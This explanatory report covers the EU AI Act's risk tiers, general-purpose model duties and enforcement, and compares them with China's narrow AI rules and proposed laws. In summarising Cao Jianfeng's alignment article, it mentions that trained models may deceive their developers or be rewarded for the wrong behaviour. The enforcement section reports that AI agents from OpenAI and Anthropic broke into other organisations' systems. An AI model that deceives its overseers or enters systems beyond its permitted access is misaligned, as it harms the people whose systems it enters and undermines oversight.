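# Cao Jianfeng on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

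## Cao Jianfeng and his commentaries on the AI Act

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who also uses the name Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It takes a risk-based approach, setting stricter duties where the expected harm is greater. Cao worked at the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, throughout the years when the EU drafted and passed the Act.

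Searches for Cao Jianfeng's name with the AI Act and with the 2021 proposal found no commentary by him on the law, not even a title. He may still have written some, since the searches did not separately cover the legislative events of 2023 and 2024. Any account of his views on the Act would be guesswork, so the law has to be explained from other sources.

### Career

Cao Jianfeng holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics and was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026, according to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Jianfeng Cao*. He is now an associate professor of law at Shenzhen University and a researcher at its Institute for Law and Technology. He also sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and is vice-chair of its counterpart in Shenzhen.

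His research fields have changed somewhat. ChinaFile's *Jeff Cao* (2018) lists AI governance and ethics, self-driving technologies, legal tech, digital intellectual property and data protection. A later profile from his Tencent years, the World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, adds platform regulation, blockchain and the metaverse. Only the Berggruen biography mentions AI safety by name, and it lists it first. Biographical notes are weak evidence of what a scholar works on, but the change fits the subject of his recent article on value alignment.

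Tencent develops AI and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate it. In a statement of principles, the company describes AI as "now widely deployed across product use cases". Global Times named Tencent in March 2024 among the Chinese companies that had set up research centers or branches in Europe. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies face increased EU compliance costs* includes one estimate of the Act's financial effect. It quotes the chief executive of Dayta AI, a much smaller Hong Kong company that sells retail analytics, who expected the Act to raise his company's research, development and testing costs by around 20 to 40 per cent.

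The institute where Cao worked is close to Tencent's management. Its dean, Jason Si, is a Tencent vice president who oversees the company's policy research, according to a biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (2026). The affiliation is worth knowing when reading anything Cao published between 2015 and 2026, but it does not show why he took any particular position.

### What the Act is and how it came about

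Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the working of the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy, human-centered AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation (European Union, *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文*, 2024, a full Chinese translation by the law professor Ding Xiaodong). It is a horizontal law, meaning that one law covers AI across all sectors instead of separate laws covering particular uses or technologies. It therefore applies to both surgical robots and software that sorts job applications, which Euronews (2021) listed among the high-risk examples when the proposal came out. The Act bans some practices outright, regulates others according to their risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products.

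*The European Union's AI Regulation* (Bakiner, 2022) traces the law to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 and a White Paper of 2020. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, adding duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models underneath products like ChatGPT. Negotiators for the institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postponed the duties for two classes of high-risk system, according to a compliance study from East China University of Political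 Science and Law (华东政法大学, *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, 2026).

Chinese accounts of this history sometimes disagree. The lawyers 王 and 张, in *复制“GDPR”吗?* ("Copying the GDPR?", after the EU's data protection law), describe the December 2022 text as the Commission's revision of its draft. 李 and 高 (2023), in *欧盟 AI 法案立法观察*, a law firm's review of the legislative process, correctly identify it as the Council's common position. The difference matters for dating any commentary. A Chinese author writing about "the revised Act" in early 2023 would have meant the Council's text, and Parliament's amendments on foundation models came later.

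Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, which Article 3 defines. Delilegal's *欧盟《人工智能法案》(中、英对照)第1-33条* (2024) prints the article in English and Chinese. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a company in Shenzhen builds software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a bank in Frankfurt, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the tool itself and used it under its own name, it would be both.

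The company in Shenzhen falls under the Act even if it has no office in Europe, because it supplies the EU market. This reach beyond the EU's borders explains much of the Chinese legal interest in the Act. The compliance study by 华东政法大学, for instance, opens with the question of whether the Act covers a Chinese company's products, systems and models, and at which level of risk.

### Cao's writing on neighboring subjects

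Cao's recent article "From Principle to Practice: Value Alignment in AI Ethics and Governance" comes closest to the subject, and its abstract is available. He wrote it alone, and it appeared in volume 26 of the *German Law Journal*. His law school, 深圳大学法学院, announced it in May 2026 in *成果推介:我院曹建峰副教授、郭丹阳助理教授分别在《德国法律杂志》第26卷发表英文论文* (2026).

Cao uses "value alignment" to mean the process of ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human values, norms and ethical principles. He argues that China should make it a strategic pillar of its AI governance. In his view, China already has a comprehensive set of laws, ethical norms and industry commitments, but these often rely on "reactive enforcement and external compliance". Alignment would instead build the constraints into the systems themselves. He thinks the gap grows as systems become more capable and autonomous, and he gives particular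 attention to large language models.

Cao treats alignment as unfinished and argues that two of its main methods have limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. In Constitutional AI, a method used by the American company Anthropic, they train it against a set of written principles. Some of the difficulties are technical. Developers can reward the wrong behavior, train on biased data, or end up with a model that deceives them. Others are moral, because people disagree about values, values change over time, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

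Cao is criticizing China's own rules, and the abstract does not mention the AI Act. The criticism would apply only partly to the Act. "Reactive" poorly describes the Act's treatment of high-risk systems, because a provider must meet the requirements before putting such a system on the market. "External compliance" fits better, because the Act imposes legal duties on companies, and a company can meet many of them through documentation and oversight without changing the values its model has learned.

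In July 2018, before the EU had proposed the AI Act, Cao contributed to a ChinaFile conversation titled "China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?" It discussed the vast amounts of data that Chinese technology companies collect and the uses this data supports, such as facial recognition.

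## Risk tiers, general-purpose models and enforcement

The AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by what people use it for. The same language model can rank job applicants in one product and filter spam in another, and the Act treats the two products very differently.

### The four risk tiers

Lawyers usually describe the Act as having four risk levels. 华东政法大学 lists them as prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with particular transparency risks, and minimal-risk applications. Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls them unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

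The top tier bans the sale and use of AI for certain practices in the EU, including social scoring. Article 5 forbids rating people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. A city that refused someone housing because of a score based on parking fines and social media posts would break this rule. An ordinary credit check would not, although AI used to assess creditworthiness usually counts as high-risk.

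A high-risk system may go on the market only if it meets requirements such as those on data, documentation and human oversight. Annex I lists the EU's existing product laws, and the bilingual text in Delilegal's *《欧盟人工智能法案——附录》(中、英对照)(13份附录)* (2024) opens with machinery, toys and recreational craft. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by these laws and the relevant law already requires an outside check of the product. Systems can also be high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. These uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so a CV-screening tool falls under this annex.

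Customer chatbots are normally subject only to a transparency rule that people must be told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The same article of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Spam filters fall into the minimal-risk tier, and the Act sets no requirements for them.

The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must disclose that it is a chatbot and meet the high-risk requirements. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so it is of little help to a company whose software scores applicants.

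### The CV tool and its conformity assessment

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace the Act's core structure to Europe's product safety regime, under which a manufacturer must establish that a product is safe before selling it and remains responsible for it afterwards. The Act applies the same requirements to software. They fit a lift more naturally than a program that ranks people, because what counts as failure is fairly settled for a lift.

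As the provider, the Shenzhen company that sells a CV tool to a bank in Frankfurt has to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. It has to check that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. If the tool learned from the past decisions of a firm that had mostly hired men, the company would have to find that out and deal with it. It also has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give the bank usable instructions, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its output well enough to overrule it.

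A high-risk system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For a CV tool, the provider does this assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Because the provider is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If the tool changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

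Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so the first independent check may come only after something has gone wrong. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied the recognized technical standards, and products such as medical devices follow the checks in their own sector's law. As a safeguard, the provider signs a statement that a regulator can later check against the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years.

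The bank has lighter duties. Simmons & Simmons, a law firm, uses almost the same example in a webinar for Chinese companies to explain that the Act can bind both parties but places stricter duties on the provider. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision.

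Small additions to the tool can change its legal position. Däubler (2024), in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价*, an article on the Act and labor law, notes that systems which analyze employees' emotions may fall under the ban. Adding such a feature could therefore turn a product the vendor may sell after completing paperwork into one it may not sell at all. Däubler also worries that the requirements will overburden very small companies and that vague provisions will be hard to apply. The word "sufficiently" in the data requirements is a fair example of such vagueness.

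### Is the Act truly risk-based?

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, thinks that regulating by risk is the right idea but that important parts of the Act fail to do it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But the legislature sorted systems into tiers in advance by type of use, so nobody estimates either quantity for a particular system before it is assigned to a tier.

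A CV tool that ranks 200 applications a year for a small firm, where a manager still reads every one, is high-risk under the Act. So is a tool that rejects two million applicants a year with almost no human review. Both face the same list of requirements, although the probability and scale of harm differ enormously. A system with a dangerous use that Annex III omits would face almost none of them. Ebers also objects that the Act takes little account of benefits. If a CV tool is less biased than the recruiters it replaces, delaying it also does harm, which the classification does not take into account. He also argues that the legislature had limited empirical evidence for the categories it chose.

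CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the paper, and Ebers states that the views in it reflect his own expertise. The support is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it does not affect the argument's logic, which anyone can check against the Act's definition.

The main reply is that fixed categories give legal certainty. The Shenzhen company can check Annex III before it writes any code and see that its tool is high-risk. Under a case-by-case test, it would have to estimate the danger of an unfinished product, and a regulator might disagree two years later. Companies would also have an interest in underestimating the risk of their own products.

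The dispute over Article 6(3) suggests that this last worry is realistic. A provider that uses the exemption must still register its system, but the European Commission proposed dropping that duty in 2025. The EU's data protection authorities responded that dropping it might encourage providers to overuse the exemption, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The Council then restored the duty in its version.

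Ebers's objection seems to describe the Act accurately, since the Act regulates categories of use, which the term "risk-based" fits only loosely. The objection is weaker as a reason to abandon the categories. The requirements allow some proportionality within a tier, since a risk management process for 200 applications can be much shorter than one for two million. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III or remove them. Ebers thinks the EU can fix most of the problem when it implements the Act, without starting over.

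### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. As the first date approached, the technical standards and guidelines that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that would delay the duties by up to 16 months, depending on when the standards and guidelines were ready. Parliament and the Council both rejected this flexible timing and asked for fixed dates. Fudan University interprets this as a preference for legal certainty over administrative discretion, much the same preference that produced the fixed tiers.

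Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. It set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date in Parliament's position |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under sectoral safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment adopted in June postponed the duties for both classes. The dates in the right-hand column predate the final negotiations, so a company planning around them should check them against the adopted text.

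The proposed delay is 16 months for the CV tool and 12 months for AI in a machine or a toy. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Parliament also wanted to delay the labeling of AI-generated audio, images and video until 2 November 2026.

Parliament and the Council were less accommodating on other points. The Commission had proposed letting companies process sensitive personal data more freely to detect bias, but both institutions would allow this only where strictly necessary. The provider of a CV tool, for example, can hardly test whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without some data on ethnicity. Both also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent.

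### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended use, so a model without a specific intended use had no obvious place in it. A large language model can draft a poem, screen a CV or write computer code, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. Fudan University similarly says that such models transfer so broadly, and that so many other products build on them, that a classification of specific uses no longer fit them.

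Both simple ways of regulating general-purpose models had drawbacks. If the EU had classed every such model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring or policing, a model that mostly wrote poems would have been subject to the same duties as a recruitment system. If it had left all the duties to the companies that build products on the models, those companies often could not have met them alone. For example, if the Shenzhen company builds its CV tool on another developer's model, it may not know what data the developer trained it on.

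Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the eventual solution as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. The Act keeps the four tiers for systems and adds a separate, two-level set of rules for models.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' right to opt out of text and data mining, and has to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

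The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks they find. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These requirements are the part of the Act closest to Cao's work on alignment, though they don't prescribe a method for giving a model good values.

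The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers can estimate the number with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate the correction.

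Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is 63 per cent of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

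The compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider above it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. This flexibility is needed because training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. The threshold is open to a criticism similar to Ebers's complaint about the tiers, because it measures an input to the model, while the harm depends on what the model can do and who has access to it. The advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can calculate the harm.

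### Enforcement

National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, which include the bans, the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. If the Frankfurt bank's CV tool runs on an American company's model, a German authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can monitor the system as well.

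The maximum fine depends on which rule a company breaks:

| Breach | Maximum fine | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities |
| Most other duties for AI systems, including high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities |
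| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts, but it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies that break the rules on AI systems. A small company with a turnover of €20 million that sold a banned system would risk at most €1.4 million, while a corporation with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €700 million. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when they set the fine.

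The duties on model providers applied for a year before the Commission could fine them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to issue fines, demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or have the provider withdraw it, which could cost a large developer more than a fine.

The first serious test of enforcement involves OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer both companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' systems. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the case, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) described the AI Office as already investigating. This seems to have been a preliminary inquiry, since on 4 December Cyprus News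 Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, still reported that the companies were expected to face investigations.

Two days later the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open before the end of December and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and three other firms.

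Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The difficulty is Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. If the agents were running on unreleased models in a company's own tests, the exemption looks relevant. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that enters another firm's servers is plainly operating outside the laboratory, even if its developer never intended that. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That argument is stronger for a model already on the market than for one the company has never released.

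## What China should adopt or avoid

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write separate rules for particular uses of AI, and Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country also needs a single law like the AI Act.

Cao's position in this debate is unknown, including which parts of the Act he would copy. His one known proposal for China is to build value alignment into AI systems. One objection is that regulators have no dependable way to check whether a model has good values, though they can check whether a company has filed a document or labeled a video. Cao himself sees limits in the main alignment methods, which makes the objection harder to answer. The proposal is compatible with both kinds of law, since a general law could require alignment of every large model and a rule on chatbots could require it of chatbots alone.

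### The rules China already has

The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's approach "small-incision" because regulators write rules for one technology, use or emerging risk at a time. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union and the Mainland* (2025), from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, contrasts this with the EU's comprehensive law and with the United States, which relies more on self-regulation and voluntary standards.

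China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Video apps and online shops must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Platforms may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Delivery platforms must protect riders' pay and rest when designing the systems that assign their orders.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed on 10 January 2023. They cover AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video. Providers must label content that might mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must also remind users to get the consent of the person concerned.

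The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that only uses a model internally. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

These measures also control political content by requiring generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a duty with no counterpart in the AI Act. Another government could copy China's method of making narrow rules quickly without copying that duty, so the two are worth comparing separately.

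China is still adding AI rules. Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports new rules in mid-2026 on AI services that imitate people and on the use of AI in finance. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes how regulation of self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) argues that China's recent AI measures, including those on generative AI, "offer little protective value" to the Chinese public. She thinks they do more to help the AI industry, by informing and coordinating it. If she is right, how fast China issues rules is a poor measure of how quickly it protects people.

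### One general law or many narrow rules

The usual argument for narrow rules is that they can be introduced quickly, and the dates seem to support it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's measures on generative AI took effect eight and a half months later, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models 32 months after the release.

Much of that difference arises because Chinese ministries and agencies issued the measures themselves, whereas the AI Act needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council. Even a narrow EU law on chatbots would have needed that agreement, and a general Chinese law would have to go through the national legislature. The comparison therefore overstates how much time a country saves by regulating one use at a time.

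Technical standards provide a better argument for narrow rules. The EU needed standards for many kinds of high-risk system at about the same time, and it postponed the high-risk duties when the standards were not ready. A regulator that writes a rule only for delivery platforms can wait until it knows how to check them, without delaying the rules for medical devices.

The main weakness of narrow rules is that they leave gaps. Suppose the Shenzhen company sells its CV tool to a bank in Shanghai instead of Frankfurt. The tool is not a service offered to the public, so the measures on generative AI do not apply even if it uses a language model. The rules on recommendation algorithms cover internet information services, a category that software used inside a personnel department fits poorly.

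The applicants still have some protection, because China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers automated decisions in general. The bank must make such decisions transparent and fair and assess their impact on applicants beforehand. If a decision has a major effect on an applicant, they can ask for an explanation and refuse to accept the decision if the software alone made it. But these duties fall mainly on the bank, because it decides how to use the data, while the AI Act places most of its duties on the company that built the tool.

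China's alternative to a horizontal AI law relies partly on its data protection law, which is also horizontal. That law fills gaps that the AI rules leave, but it regulates the handling of personal data and was not written to make AI systems accurate or robust.

A general law covers CV tools from the start, but lawmakers have to guess which uses will turn out to be dangerous. Whether this is the better approach depends largely on whether lawmakers can foresee harmful uses better than regulators can react to them. The two models differ less on this than they seem to, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law.

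Some European writers see merit in China's method of regulating AI segment by segment. *Comparative Analysis of AI Regulation*, an essay from September 2024, suggests that a future "EU AI Act 2.0" may work better if it takes this approach. But several Chinese scholars want a general law in addition to the rules for each segment.

### Adjusting the rules to the setting of use

In *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI Legislation: The EU's Experience and China's Path"), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) find five faults in China's current legislation: unclear goals, an incomplete structure, uncertainty about which body regulates, rigid methods of regulation, and gaps in jurisdiction. To fix these, they propose legislation that combines a general part for all AI with specific parts for particular fields. Regulators would adjust the requirements to the setting in which people use a system.

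Xu and Zhang argue that a country needs a general AI law because all AI regulation needs some common principles, which narrow rules cannot supply. The law should let regulators tighten or loosen the duties for each setting, they say, because the same technology carries different risks in different settings and those risks change. They also want the law to set clear minimum safety requirements, partly to stop officials from treating everything as a security matter and stifling the industry.

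Adjustable duties are harder to plan for than the EU's fixed list. If a regulator could change the duties whenever it reassessed hiring software, the Shenzhen company might build a product to one standard and have to sell it under another. The safety floor would limit how far a regulator could relax the duties, but companies mostly worry about sudden tightening. A fixed notice period before any change would reduce that risk.

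*人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of AI Risk"), a 2024 Chinese law article on the AI Act, makes a more radical proposal. It traces the Act's problems to the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly. The Act combines the risk of faulty products with the risk to fundamental rights, and the article considers the resulting tiers unscientific and rigid. It concludes that China should not simply imitate the EU.

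Under this proposal, the law would mainly regulate finished products that contain AI, or whoever uses AI. The state would regulate AI developers on national security and major public safety, and developers would otherwise regulate themselves. The law would treat public authorities differently from companies. For AI sold on the market, it would rely heavily on tort law, which lets people sue for compensation after they are injured.

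Tort law works much better for some of these harms than for others. The owner of a robot lawnmower knows when it has injured someone, and can show the damage to a court. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked the applications, let alone that it marked down her university. Even if she finds out, her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, although the same fault affects thousands of people. Checks before sale are most useful for this kind of harm, so hiring software is poorly suited to the lighter treatment.

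China already has official guidance that grades risk by the setting of use, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. This guidance is version 2.0 of China's AI governance framework, released in September 2025, which ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* compares with the AI Act. Grading by scale would meet Ebers's complaint that the Act treats small and very large uses alike. But the framework is guidance, without the Act's fines, so its drafters have not had to settle the borderline cases that companies would contest in court.

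*中國人工智能立法:從防風險到求適配* ("China's AI Legislation: From Preventing Risks to Seeking a Fit"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, opposes building a law around any list of risks. It splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into *zhi*, roughly understanding, and *neng*, roughly the power to do things, and attributes many risks to a mismatch between the two. It therefore argues that the law should aim to fit a system's understanding and power to the task people give it.

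This distinguishes between products that a list of uses would treat alike. A program that can send rejection letters but cannot recognize an unusual career is more dangerous than one that only suggests candidates to a recruiter, though both are hiring tools. Understanding is hard to measure, however. A company can look up a use in an annex, but it would need an agreed test of "understanding" to know whether its product fitted the task, and a legislature would have to write that test.

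### Permits for a negative list

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model AI law in August 2023. The proposal has no official status. The English version is DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023).

The model law uses a "negative list" of AI activities that require a permit. Webster and colleagues (2023), in *Forum*, note that it would also create a National AI Office to prevent fragmented regulation. Seven government bodies jointly issued the measures on generative AI, which suggests why the drafters might want such an office.

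A permit is stricter than most of the AI Act's requirements, including the requirement that providers assess their own CV tools. If China put hiring software on the negative list, the Shenzhen company would have to wait for officials to approve its product. Otherwise, it would not need a permit.

The case for the list is that officials have limited time and should spend it on the most dangerous activities. This argument holds only while the list is short. An official who approves a harmful product takes the blame, while few people notice a useful product that never got a permit, so the office would have more reason to add activities than to remove them. The list also has the same problem as the EU's tiers, because somebody still has to decide in advance which categories are dangerous.

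The model law treats foundation models separately. Webster and colleagues say it provides for oversight through social responsibility reports and also requires human control. The reporting requirement is less demanding for developers than the AI Act's obligations, at least for models with systemic risk.

China could adopt the AI Act's horizontal form and still treat copyright very differently, as a rival draft from March 2024 shows. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. It would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and would protect intellectual property in content that people make with AI. The AI Act, by contrast, upholds authors' opt-outs and leaves the ownership of AI-assisted works to other laws.

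### Doubts about the Brussels effect

The Act might influence China regardless of what Chinese scholars recommend. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Companies can spread the rules by applying them worldwide, because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and governments can spread them by copying them into their own law.

The Act legally covers only the tool that the Shenzhen company sells in Frankfurt. A Brussels effect would occur if the company also used the European version in Shanghai, where the Act does not apply.

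Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗?* ("Will the EU's AI Governance Produce a Brussels Effect?"), doubt that the EU can spread its AI rules abroad as it did its rules on data and the environment, because Europe trails the United States and China in AI development and investment, and China has its own regulatory model. Competition between regulators with strong industries behind them may therefore block the effect. Su and Shen want China to stay close to the principles countries already agree on, combine general and specific laws, and compete for a leading position in global AI governance.

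Their argument is stronger for some products than for others. Software is easy to divide into versions, so the Shenzhen company can include logs and an override button in Frankfurt and leave them out in Shanghai. But once it has paid for bias tests and fixed the tool, it has little reason to sell the worse version at home. Large models are harder to divide because training a separate one for Europe is expensive. EU rules that affect training data might therefore spread further than rules on instructions or documentation.

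A Brussels effect depends mainly on how much foreign companies want European customers, so weak European AI companies do not by themselves prevent one. Their weakness does give other governments less reason to copy the EU's rules, but there is some evidence of copying. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk tier.

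The EU's delays have since made Chinese commentators more skeptical. Jin Yao (2026) writes in the Caixin commentary *欧盟人工智能法案的仓促转身* ("The EU AI Act's Hasty Turn") that the Act's makers began revising it before most of it had taken effect. Zhang Rui (2026) warns in *欧盟AI治理完成重大战略转向* ("EU AI Governance Completes a Major Strategic Turn") that Europe could become a "regulatory laboratory" that writes rules for technology developed elsewhere. He also describes a cliff effect, in which a small company that grows into a medium-sized one suddenly faces the full set of duties. China could avoid this by phasing duties in as companies grow.

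Zhang Rui's article appeared in July 2026 but describes the amendment as still under negotiation, although the EU had adopted it in June. He also praises its flexible timing, which Parliament and the Council had both rejected. His broader point about Europe's priorities is better supported. In June the EU proposed a law to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years. In a People's Daily Online commentary on 4 December, *欧洲人工智能想突围,不能只啃规则老本* (roughly, Europe cannot live off its rules alone), Niu Ruifei (2026) described a summit in Dublin as an attempt to regain ground in the industry. However, the EU postponed the high-risk duties but kept the tiers, so the retreat is weaker evidence against the Act's design than these commentaries imply.

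Shen has meanwhile become more interested in exporting China's own approach. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* ("The Two-Way Interaction of International and Domestic AI Law", 2025), Shen and 陈徐安黎 praise rules tied to particular settings for their quick response and want Chinese law to have effects abroad.

### Where Chinese legislation stands

The symposium *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), reports that by 2024 most Chinese scholars in the field supported an AI law, but that its goals, structure and specific rules remained in dispute.

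In April 2025, Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the national legislature's constitution and law committee, saw no immediate need for a comprehensive AI law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Another legislative official, Wang Hongyu, later signaled new priorities but broadly the same policy, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount*.

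Yao Xu of Fudan University defended gradual lawmaking in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (May 2026). Yao observes that the broader effects of something new may become visible only after ten years or so, and recommends "moving fast in small steps". A small rule is easier to correct than a general law. But regulators may keep adding rules without correcting the old ones, and companies may then need lawyers to find out which rules apply.

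AI legislation was in China's legislative plans for 2025 and 2026, according to The Legal 500, but the authorities have not published an official draft. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

The announcement does not clearly favor either model. "AI legislation" could mean one general law or a faster series of narrow ones. Standards for the whole life cycle sound more like the AI Act, which makes providers of high-risk systems manage risks from design through use, but regulators could also write such standards separately for cars, chatbots and medical software. Perhaps the most likely result is a short general law that sets common principles, divides responsibility among regulators more clearly,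 and leaves existing rules in force. That would be close to what Xu and Zhang propose, and it would let China pass a general law without adopting the EU's tiers, which Zhou was reluctant to use.
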